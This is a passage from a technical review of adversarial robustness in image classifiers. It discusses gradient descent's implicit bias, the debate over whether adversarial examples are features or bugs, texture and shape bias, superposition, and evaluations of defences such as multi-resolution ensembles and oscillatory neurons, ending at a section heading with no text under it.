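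The slowness also depends on the loss. The exponential and logistic losses keep decreasing as scores grow, so the weights keep growing too. Min and Vidal use the squared loss, which has fixed target scores, and prove that the network comes close to the robust one within a limited time. Some variants of gradient descent that increase the step size as the loss shrinks are much faster for linear classifiers, but nobody has shown that they keep the same implicit bias in networks with hidden units.

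### The bias of adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the loss, but gradient descent still has to choose among the rules that fit. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, worked out the choice for a linear classifier under an L∞ budget c. The worst perturbation lowers an example's score by c times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁, so the training loss is

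sum over examples of ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + c‖w‖₁))

If some linear rule classifies every perturbed example correctly, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest L2 margin around the whole set of allowed perturbations. Earlier work proved this only for extremely small steps, but Feng and Paudice prove it for any constant step size. The direction converges at a rate of ln ln t / ln t, which is again very slow, and they show that this rate cannot be improved in general.

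One of their examples has two training points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both in class 1, and an attack can change each input by up to 0.25. Ordinary training gives the second input half as much weight as the first. An attack can reduce the first point's second input to zero, and adversarial training drives that input's share of the weight to zero.

In this case, the attacks enlarge the training data but don't change the learner's preference. The classifier must be right on every perturbation within the L∞ budget. Among the classifiers that meet this requirement, gradient descent still prefers the one with the largest L2 margin, as it does in ordinary training of a linear classifier.

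The worst-case loss behaves less predictably than the ordinary loss. Feng and Paudice prove that for any budget and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss is still well above its minimum after that many steps and continues to rise occasionally no matter how long training runs. Their experiments with neural networks measure the curvature of the loss, so they do not show which solution adversarial training leads to in a network with hidden units.

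### From ten clusters to photographs

The fragility theorems hold for two-layer networks on artificial clusters, and they measure perturbations by the L2 norm. Their formal conditions are demanding even for such data. Li and colleagues require the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. If the unstated constant were 1, ten clusters would need ten billion dimensions. Frei and colleagues' conditions cannot be met in 3,072 dimensions for any number of clusters when the noise is as high as in their experiment. The experiments found the predicted behaviour anyway, so the conditions probably reflect the limits of the proofs more than those of the effect.

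The size of the perturbation is a bigger obstacle. In the ten-cluster example, the perturbation of 17.5 is nearly a third of the length of the input, which would be obvious in a photograph. A CIFAR-10 picture with typical values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, and the usual L∞ budget allows a perturbation of at most 1.7, or about 6% of that length. In the averaging network with k clusters, the ratio of perturbation to input length is 1/√k, so reaching 6% would take about 250 clusters. Ordinary networks often fail under much smaller changes, which would require even more clusters.

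Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks similarly merge many small patterns, each robust and meaningful by itself, into one fragile feature. They regard this averaging as one form of a broader bias toward simple rules. Other researchers have tested for that bias in experiments on the features that trained networks use.

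## Experiments on which features networks use

A preference for simple or fragile rules is hard to observe directly, but researchers can alter the training pictures or their labels, train a network on the result, and see what it has learned. Much of this work began as an attempt to explain why networks trained separately often make the same errors.

### Transfer between networks

To measure transfer, an evaluator makes adversarial examples for one network and feeds them to a second, separately trained network. The transfer rate is the share that also fool the second network. In a stricter version, the evaluator aims each attack at a chosen wrong class and counts only the examples that the second network also assigns to that class.

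Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, ran the stricter test on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18s trained from different random starting weights. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, PGD produced the chosen class on the attacked network in 99.6% of cases and on a new network in 52.1%. With an L2 budget of 2.5, five times the usual one, the rates were 99.9% and 82.5%. A new network that got every picture wrong, picking among the nine wrong classes at random, would have given the chosen class 11% of the time.

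Those networks had the same architecture, but adversarial examples often fool networks with other architectures too. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon note in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that attacks aimed at a chosen class tend to transfer less well. Attackers can also use transfer to fool commercial models whose parameters they cannot see.

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, which is called transfer. The essay *ironing out the squiggles* points out that transfer is hard to explain if gradient descent, a fairly crude procedure, gives each network its own quirks wherever the training data leaves it free. Programs that different people wrote in a hurry would all have bugs, but probably not the same ones, so shared errors need a shared cause. The networks in most transfer experiments share both their training data and much of their inductive bias, so transfer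 alone cannot show which of the two is responsible.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, partly separated the effect of the data from that of the learner. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, to predict labels, and adversarial examples transferred well among them. They also trained networks by methods that do not use labels. In contrastive learning, for example, a network learns to produce similar internal signals for two altered copies of the same picture, and a simple linear classifier then learns to read labels from those signals. Adversarial examples transferred poorly between these networks and the ordinary ones, even when both were ResNet-50s. All the networks trained on the same pictures, so the data alone did not determine the errors, and the training task mattered much more than the architecture.

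### Training on perturbations

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* uses non-robust features to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. A feature is a function f that turns a picture x into a number. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. In the ten-point example, height is a non-robust feature if the attacker can move each point by 2 mm.

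The main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures.
2. Choose a new class for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every picture to the next class in the list. Under the fixed rule, cats become "deer" and dogs become "frogs".
3. Use PGD to perturb the picture until the network assigns it to the new class. On CIFAR-10 the budget is an L2 norm of 0.5, so the picture looks almost unchanged.
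4. Replace the correct label with the new class.
5. Train a new network, from scratch and without attacks, on these pictures and labels only.
6. Test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

The training set in step 5 looks mislabelled to a person, but the new networks still did far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. The researchers also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine, such as dogs, birds and insects.

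| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, labels moved by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives the more informative result. A network that had learned from the visible content of those pictures would call an ordinary dog a "frog", and its accuracy would be close to zero. The actual network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unperturbed pictures.

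In the ten-point example, if we push each cross up by 2 mm and relabel it a circle, and push each circle down by 2 mm and relabel it a cross, the new "circles" are all on the left and just above the line. A learner can fit the new labels with either "left means circle" or "above means circle". The left-right rule gets every ordinary point wrong, while the height rule gets every one right. Good accuracy on ordinary points therefore shows that height is a real pattern in the data, and that the learner used it rather than the sturdier left-right pattern, which fitted the altered training set just as well.

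In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove the fragile patterns. For each training picture, say of a ship, they altered another picture chosen at random until it produced matching signals in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. They then labelled the altered picture "ship". The new training set should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on it, without any attacks, had 85.40% clean accuracy and 48.20% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 95.25% and 4.49% after training on the original pictures. When the researchers built the set with an ordinary network instead, the ResNet-50 trained on it had 87.68% clean accuracy and almost no robustness.

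So altering only the data can make an ordinary learner much more robust. But the altered data came from a network trained on attacks, and every picture reflected the features that network used. The data carried one learner's bias to another, as the synthetic pictures from diffusion models did.

The gain in robustness was also modest. At an L2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 21.85%, compared with 70.90% for direct adversarial training. Li and colleagues measured 18.93% with AutoAttack on a similar dataset at the same budget. Accuracy fell to 12.37% under an L∞ budget of 4/255, which allows an L2 norm of up to 0.87. With training methods that do not use labels, robustness nearly disappeared, with accuracy as low as 0.23% in the worst case.

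### Features or bugs

The journal *Distill* published several replies to these experiments in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) checked whether some robust features had leaked into the perturbed pictures. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can change it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is uncorrelated with the label before the attack but slightly correlated with it afterwards, and a network could learn from that correlation. Under a fixed rule that labels every dog "cat", the attack moves the feature only from −1 to −0.9, so it still indicates a dog, contrary to the label.

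Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten features, all provably robust. With the random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary pictures, so a good part of the random-label result may not depend on fragile patterns. With the fixed rule, it reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-rule result is therefore more reliable, despite its lower accuracy.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are not perturbed. Wallace briefly trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, to about 63% accuracy, and had it label the training pictures. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 pictures that the first got wrong, using its wrong labels. The new network correctly classified 49.7% of ordinary test pictures. In another version, a network trained to read handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothes,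 calling a dress an "8", for example. A new network trained only on these labelled pictures correctly read 91.04% of real digits.

Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which the labels pass on what the first network learned. A frog detector that reacts to green backgrounds will label a horse on grass "frog", and a network trained on that mistake learns to associate green with frogs. The original researchers, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). They agreed that the new network was learning the first one's features, but argued that this was their own hypothesis, because useless features would have produced a useless network. I find this answer mostly convincing. Wallace's results make it less surprising that a network can learn from wrong labels, but they don't explain the 43.7% result, where the perturbation had to carry the useful information.

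Nakkiran's objection goes deeper. He built adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful features at all. His attack uses the network he wants to fool, f, and ten other networks trained on the same task, f₁ to f₁₀. Instead of only lowering f's loss for the target class t, it minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where y is the correct class. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the other ten on the right one. Any change that resembles the target class in general would mislead the ten networks as well, so the attack has to find errors peculiar to f. With an L∞ budget of 8/255 it still fooled f 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the examples transferred to a new network that was not among the ten.

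He then repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed rule. A network trained on his examples classified only 2.5% of ordinary pictures correctly and gave 75.9% of them the shifted label. For example, it called dogs "frogs", as expected if it had learned from the visible content of its training pictures. This leaves little doubt that some adversarial examples are simply errors specific to one network.

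In his comparison with standard PGD, the network trained on PGD examples with an L∞ budget gave the correct class for 23.7% of ordinary pictures and the shifted class for 40.4%, so it followed the visible content more often than the perturbation. With an L2 budget, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%, so the network followed the perturbation more often, as Engstrom and colleagues also found with their networks. Networks therefore do not prefer fragile patterns in every setting, and the strength of the preference depends on how the experimenter makes the perturbations.

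Nakkiran also constructed data with no fragile direction. Every picture is all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel then made it fail on almost every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. It learned the robust rule early and lost it while fitting the wrong labels.

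Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They had meant to claim only that many adversarial examples are features, so that fixing the plain errors would not be enough. They also thought the results supported their account of transfer. In an earlier test, they had trained five architectures on the relabelled pictures, and the architectures that learned most were also fooled most often by the original adversarial examples. Nakkiran's examples fit the same pattern, since they don't transfer and networks learn nothing from them.

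Researchers still dispute how useful the fragile patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) credits them with "much if not all" of the high accuracy of networks on image datasets. The relabelling experiment does not support so strong a claim, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.3% to 43.7%. Li and colleagues also question the patterns' value. They built a training set from the features of an ordinary network and used it to train models by several methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a network trained to predict labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy it reached with ordinary pictures, while contrastive learning kept 7.4% and a diffusion model 14.1%. With pictures built from a robust network's features, all three kept between 77% and 88%.

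Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training and are not "real" features. That conclusion depends on what "real" means, because a pattern that predicts the labels of new pictures exists in the data whether or not every training method can use it. Their result does show, however, that the learner strongly influences which patterns become part of a classifier.

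### Texture and shape

Perturbations that look like noise to a person reveal little about which features a network normally uses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) studied those features using patterns people can see. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one whose shape was shown 95.9% of the time. A ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time, and three other convolutional networks did so between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time.

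Texture alone is enough to classify many ImageNet pictures. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, and not their arrangement, had the correct class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes but made the textures useless for classification. On the repainted pictures, the small-patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose shape in 81% of cases where shape and texture indicated different classes, so its architecture had not prevented it from using shape.

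The retrained network was also more robust to most kinds of noise and distortion. These changes were not adversarial, so the experiment does not show that relying on shape protects a network against the worst-case changes an attacker would look for.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding. In the conflicting pictures, the texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it for a network to use. Some "textures" also contained shapes, such as rows of small bottles. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

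Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time from images and measured the remaining accuracy. Smoothing away texture left a standard ResNet-50 with 80% of its original accuracy. Cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, which destroys the overall shape, left 83%. A 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of objects, left only 28%. They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape.

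The comparison is slightly uneven because, by the researchers' own measures, this kind of smoothing removed only about half of the texture, while shuffling on the finer grid removed more than 80% of the shape information. A network could rely heavily on texture and still do well with half of it. The two experiments also measure different things, since a network may follow texture when it conflicts with shape, yet do well without texture when shape remains.

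The effect of training is a more solid result. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on the finer grid, compared with 28% for the same architecture without that recipe and 76% for people. The recipe includes stronger data augmentation, so it changes the data as well as the training procedure, but a network trained on the original ImageNet photographs evidently does not have to depend so much on local detail.

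### Fine detail and simple rules

A picture combines broad patches of light and colour, called low frequencies, with detail that changes from pixel to pixel, called high frequencies. Blurring removes the high frequencies. If networks use fine detail that people barely notice, faint noise-like perturbations could change their answers without changing ours.

According to *Malevolent Machine Learning* in Communications of the ACM, Haohan Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that networks performed worse on pictures without high frequencies. That may just be because blurred pictures are unfamiliar to the networks. In the *Distill* discussion, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer gave stronger evidence that networks can use high frequencies by training models on those frequencies alone. The models learned to classify pictures from detail that looks meaningless to people, as Engstrom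 and colleagues acknowledged.

High frequencies cannot fully explain adversarial examples. One defence rebuilt each picture with a generative model, which left out most of the fine noise that attacks usually add. It resisted attacks at first, but other researchers later fooled it by warping pictures on a larger scale.

Simplicity bias is a more general proposal. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks take a shortcut, asking "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" Shah and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks can ignore a robust feature if a simpler one is enough. For example, suppose every truck in the training pictures has a faint grey dot in one corner and no car does. The dot is simpler to detect than the shape of a truck. Once a network gets every label right from the dot, little of the loss remains to make it learn the shape, and an attacker needs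 to change only the dot to fool it.

This is inductive bias in the strict sense, because both rules fit the data perfectly. It is also consistent with the theorems in which gradient descent averages several patterns into one fragile feature, although their proofs use the size of the weights rather than simplicity itself. But in Nakkiran's black and white pictures, the simple rule was robust, and the network became fragile when it moved on to something more complicated. A preference for simplicity therefore hurts robustness only if the simplest pattern that works is easy to reverse.

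### What adversarially trained networks learn

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* includes a small theory of how adversarial training changes the use of features. It concerns two classes with Gaussian noise. If the noise is independent in each direction, the most accurate linear rule gives each direction a weight equal to the class average divided by the variance v. Adversarial training with an L2 budget makes the learner act as if the variance were larger:

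v′ = v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

The term 1/λ is zero without an attacker and rises with small budgets.

Suppose one class has its centre at (1, 0.1) and the other at (−1, −0.1), with variances of 1 and 0.01. The two inputs are equally informative, because each input's average is one standard deviation from zero. The ordinary weights, 1 and 10, give a rule that is 92% accurate, but its boundary is only 0.20 from each centre. If 1/λ is 0.1, the learner acts as if the variances were 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.73. The boundary moves to 0.82 from each centre, and clean accuracy drops to 86%.

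The ordinary rule has the tilt that Tanay and Griffin described, but here the tilt comes from a pattern that helps classification, so the training objective is enough to explain it.

Images that researchers generate to match the internal signals of an adversarially trained network have recognisable edges and combinations of colours, whereas images made from an ordinary network's signals can look like noise. Adversarially trained networks are also better at some tasks that depend on visible patterns. For example, style transfer, in which software alters a photograph until a network's signals for it resemble those for a painting, works with an adversarially trained ResNet but fails with an ordinary one.

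Engstrom and colleagues looked into why style transfer also works with two older networks, VGG and AlexNet, whose answers are not much more robust than an ordinary ResNet's. They found that the first few layers of both were almost as hard to disturb as those of the robust ResNet. So a network can have robust features in its early layers and still give fragile answers because of what its later layers do with them.

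Robust features may differ from the ones people use. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues found that completely different images can lead a network to the same prediction, and adversarially trained networks seem more prone to this. Training a network to ignore small changes can also make it ignore changes that matter.

### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to the way networks store features. Many researchers think of each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's signals. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

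Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. If two directions of length 1 have an inner product of 0.1, activating one feature at strength 1 also registers as 0.1 of the other. The network can learn a threshold that ignores such small signals, which works as long as few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. Raising fifty features by only 0.05 each, when each overlaps the target feature by 0.1, adds 0.25 to the target. These small effects add up as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, with features in place of pixels, and the error can grow from layer to layer.

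Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition, the storing of more features than units, by changing how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them per unit and became easier to attack with perturbations a tenth as long as the input. The trend dipped once, when features arranged themselves in opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training made the networks store fewer features. In one pair of networks, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

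Nobody can count the features in a large network, so the evidence there is indirect. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's signals using a few active features at a time. These worked better on adversarially trained ResNet-18s than on an ordinary one, as would be expected if adversarial training reduces the overlap between features. But signals that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to approximate. In another test, images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features in the network's last stage as clean images did, but the fast gradient sign method hardly changed the number.

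Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but acknowledge they can't show this without a way to control superposition in real networks. Their account suggests that training on perturbations works because an attack combines signals from many features that are useful in themselves. This account differs from feature averaging, where the network is fragile because it fails to keep useful patterns apart at all.

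Superposition is also hard to attribute to the data or the learner alone. It is worthwhile when features are rare, which is a property of the data. But the training procedure makes the network store more features than it has room for, instead of dropping the less useful ones.

### Useful artefacts

Another possibility in the dispute over features and bugs, raised by a philosophical argument, is that some of the patterns are artefacts. An artefact is a repeatable pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to fall as the train passes, although the horn itself hasn't changed. The effect isn't random noise, and someone who understands it can use it to work out the train's speed.

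A mathematical example is closer to what a network does. If you approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, though it misrepresents the signal's height there. A network also approximates sharp distinctions with many simple parts, and might for similar reasons produce patterns that predict the label.

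On this view, we need to know where a pattern comes from and when it will mislead before we can trust it, even if it predicts well. People tend to trust patterns that look natural to them, but evolution shaped our sense of what looks natural for survival. Some scientific problems, perhaps including predicting how a protein folds, may depend on patterns we cannot perceive, so discarding every pattern people can't recognise might throw away useful knowledge.

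The argument predates most of the relevant evidence and includes no numerical prediction. Still, Li and colleagues' results are roughly what would be expected if the fragile patterns were artefacts, since the patterns were useful mainly to networks trained in the same way. The patterns could also be ordinary ones in the pictures that only some training methods can detect.

### Data and bias together

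Nakkiran objects that, under the formal definition, every dataset has non-robust features. For any robust feature, one can build a second feature that gives the same values on all real pictures but the opposite values on pictures very close to them. This second feature is useful but non-robust, and building it doesn't change the data. Whether a dataset "contains" a non-robust feature therefore depends on which functions the learner might use.

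*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* acknowledges that its definition allows odd constructions of this kind, but its experiments show that some patterns predict the label by themselves and change with the perturbation. Without such patterns, the new network could not have reached 43.7% accuracy under the fixed rule. A fragile twin of a robust feature would have taught it nothing useful, because the attack would have reversed the twin while the robust feature behind it still matched the wrong label.

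The data must therefore contain those patterns, but a network does not have to use them. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that some useful fragile features might be learnable only by certain architectures. The original paper also describes an artificial dataset for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust rule exists. Standard training on it produces an accurate but fragile rule, and only adversarial training produces the robust one. Because the fragile pattern adds no accuracy on that dataset, the preference for it must come from the learner.

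An experiment with photographs of faces shows that changing the training method can greatly shift this preference, even when the data stay the same. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) wanted to stop attackers from reconstructing recognisable faces from a trained classifier. They reversed adversarial training, rewarding the network for relying on non-robust features, which contain little that a person could recognise. In a ResNet-152, the share of reconstructions that another network could identify fell from 84% to 6.5%. The classifier remained accurate but became easier to fool with adversarial examples.

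For real photographs, the learner is less to blame the more accuracy fragile patterns add beyond what sturdier ones could provide. The clean accuracy lost under adversarial training is a rough upper estimate of that extra accuracy, because some of the loss comes from a shortage of data and computing power. On CIFAR-10, the best robust network is now within four points of the best ordinary one on clean pictures. Sturdier patterns therefore seem able to replace most of what fragile ones contribute there, so the learner's preference probably explains much of the network's reliance on fragile patterns.

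## Experiments that change the learner

If a wrong bias makes networks rely on fragile patterns, a learner with a better bias should become robust when trained only on ordinary pictures. Min and Vidal proved that their altered activation function achieves this for artificial clusters. Nobody has such a proof for photographs, so researchers test those networks by attacking them, and the evidence depends on how strong the attack is. An attack may fail because the change to the learner moved the decision boundary, or only because it masked the gradients that the attack uses.

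### Visual cortex, object parts and transformers

In 2020, Dapello and colleagues replaced the first layer of standard ImageNet networks with a fixed simulation of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. The simulated layer filters the image for edges and stripes, then adds random noise like that of real neurons. The altered networks scored about 18 points higher than the unaltered ones on a combined measure of performance under white-box attacks and ordinary image corruptions. Because the new layer adds noise, its results need to be tested as carefully as those of any randomized defence.

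In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues added part labels to the training data. Their network first marks which pixels belong to which part of an object, such as a head or a wheel, and a very small classifier then names the object from this map. At equal robust accuracy, its clean accuracy was up to 15 points higher than that of a ResNet-50 trained without part labels. Both networks used adversarial training, so the experiment shows that part labels can improve that method but doesn't test whether they can replace it.

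Results for transformers conflict. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) lists five studies that found vision transformers modestly more robust than convolutional networks and five that dispute this. One of the latter, by Bai and colleagues (2021), matched the training conditions and found that convolutional networks could be just as robust with the transformers' training recipe. Without adversarial training, the choice between the two architectures makes no difference under the full CIFAR-10 budget. *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024) tested an ordinary transformer and an ordinary ResNet-18 with AutoAttack, and both had a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

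### An ensemble over several resolutions

People see an object as a stream of slightly different views, because their eyes constantly jitter and their vision is blurrier away from the centre of gaze. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suspected that this makes human vision more robust, and built a classifier along the same lines:

1. Make four versions of a CIFAR-10 picture, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide. Add noise to each, shift it by up to three pixels, and vary its contrast and colour slightly.
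2. Enlarge the versions to the same size, stack them, and train a network to classify the whole stack at once.
3. Train a simple classifier on the signals of each internal layer. An attack that makes the last layer answer "car" for a dog usually leaves the answers of most earlier layers unchanged.
4. Combine the layers' answers with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer.

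Suppose two layers score "dog" 2 and "cat" 0, while a third, which the attack has fooled, scores "dog" 0 and "cat" 9. The average is 1.3 for "dog" and 3 for "cat", so the fooled layer decides the answer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which gives 0 and −2 for the first two layers and −9 and 0 for the third. It then subtracts each class's highest score, which is zero for both classes here, and takes the median. "Dog" wins by 0 to −2. (For layers of unequal quality, the rule takes the third-highest score instead of the median.)

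Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet and trained it on CIFAR-10 without any attacked pictures. Under the randomized version of AutoAttack, which averages gradients over repeated runs, the stacked versions alone gave 41.44% robust accuracy. Adding the internal layers raised this to 53.12%, and combining three such networks raised it to 71.88%, close to the best adversarially trained network of the time. These figures come from only 128 pictures, so the last one could be off by about eight points.

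The attacks also looked meaningful. When an attacker started from a blank picture and altered it so that the model would assign it to a class, the result resembled that class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually make sense to people will also be robust.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the ensemble with its designers' code and attacked it in stages. The table shows its accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures at the usual budget.

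| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, run on a copy that averages the layers, then transferred | 32.6% |
| Gradients also averaged over several random runs | 27.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

The largest drop came from attacking a copy without the CrossMax rule, which had been hiding useful gradients. Perturbations that fooled the copy often fooled the original too. Combining this attack with a second one left accuracy at 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and at 13.6% on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack had left it at 47.9%. An existing check would have revealed the problem. It retrains a network's last layer so that every picture has an error nearby, then tests whether the defence's original attack can find one. Here the attack found one only 60% of the time.

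An early version of the re-test reported nearly zero robust accuracy, but its attack contained an error. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that each round of the attack started from the previous round's altered picture, so after 20 rounds a change could reach 160/255 instead of the intended limit of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. Fort also attacked a stronger version of the ensemble within that limit and measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100.

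The new design may have made the network somewhat more robust, since an ordinary network gets 0%. But most of the reported gain came from testing with a weak attack. The result also counts against using meaningful-looking gradients as a test of robustness, because this network had them and still failed on almost nine pictures in ten.

### Oscillating units

An ordinary unit outputs a number. Miyato and colleagues replaced it with an arrow of length 1, which can change only its direction. Their design adapts the Kuramoto model, which describes how oscillators that influence one another fall into step. Each arrow x is a list of N numbers, and at each step the network computes

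Δx = Ωx + Proj( y + sum of J·x′ )

The term Ωx rotates the arrow at a learned rate, y is a pull that depends on the picture, and J·x′ is the pull from a neighbouring arrow x′, with a learned strength J. Proj keeps only the part of the total pull that is perpendicular to x. The network adds Δx to x, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats this a few times. It then passes on signals that depend only on the arrows' directions relative to one another. If a perturbation turns a few arrows the wrong way, their neighbours may pull them back.

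A convolutional network of these units, with N = 2 and no attacked pictures in training, had 88.91% clean accuracy. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 58.91% when the attack averaged gradients over the arrows' random starting directions. A control network with the same layout but ordinary units had 93.46% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

Miyato and colleagues also tested whether training on noise would have the same effect. A ResNet trained on noisy pictures reached 25.5% robust accuracy, compared with 64.9% for an oscillating network with similar clean accuracy. Training on noise could therefore explain all the robust accuracy that the multi-resolution ensemble kept after its re-test, but not the oscillating network's score under AutoAttack.

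### Adding predictive pretraining

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, combined the oscillating units with a form of training that needs no labels, and called the result Oscillatory Predictive Learning. It has two stages:

1. The network receives a picture and two copies altered in different ways. It learns to predict its internal signals for one copy from its signals for the other, and a second predictor learns to recover the signals for the original picture. Meanwhile, the software keeps a slowly changing average of the network's weights.
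2. The averaged network gets a new final layer and learns to classify pictures from their labels in the ordinary way.

Each stage lasts 400 passes through the training pictures, and neither uses attacks. The pretraining method, X-PhiNet, is based on a theory of how the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, predicts signals over time.

Habibi and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately and together on CIFAR-10. They used the randomized version of AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255 and averaged each gradient over 20 runs.

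| Units | Predictive pretraining | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ResNet-50) | No | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| Ordinary (ResNet-50) | Yes | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| Oscillating | No | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| Oscillating | Yes | 86.81% | 76.63% |

The last figure is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. On CIFAR-100, the full method reached 50.44%. It took about 358 times less computation to train than Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Its CIFAR-10 score is not comparable with the benchmark record, which it slightly exceeds, because the record was measured with the standard AutoAttack.

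Pretraining doesn't help the ordinary network, so the oscillating units seem to be the main source of the robustness. The kind of prediction also matters. An older method called SimSiam gave 74.80% with the same units, while another, BYOL, gave 46.15%, worse than no pretraining.

The result is very sensitive to N, the number of dimensions in which each arrow can point. Raising N from 2 to 4 and leaving the other main settings unchanged increased clean accuracy to 92.06% but cut robust accuracy to 0.03%. Miyato and colleagues had found the same collapse in robust accuracy without this pretraining. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that two-dimensional arrows synchronise more tightly. A two-dimensional arrow can only turn clockwise or anticlockwise, whereas a four-dimensional one can turn in three independent directions, which may let a perturbation turn it despite its neighbours' pull. They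 have no way to predict which settings will be robust. Letting the arrows interact for five steps per layer instead of three lowered clean accuracy to 65.36% and robust accuracy to 54.05%.

If these figures hold, they are strong evidence for the weak form of the bias claim, because the training pictures and labels stay the same and changing one number in the design determines whether the network is robust. But the same pattern would appear if two-dimensional arrows made the network harder to attack without making it more robust.

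### Whether the 76.6% will hold

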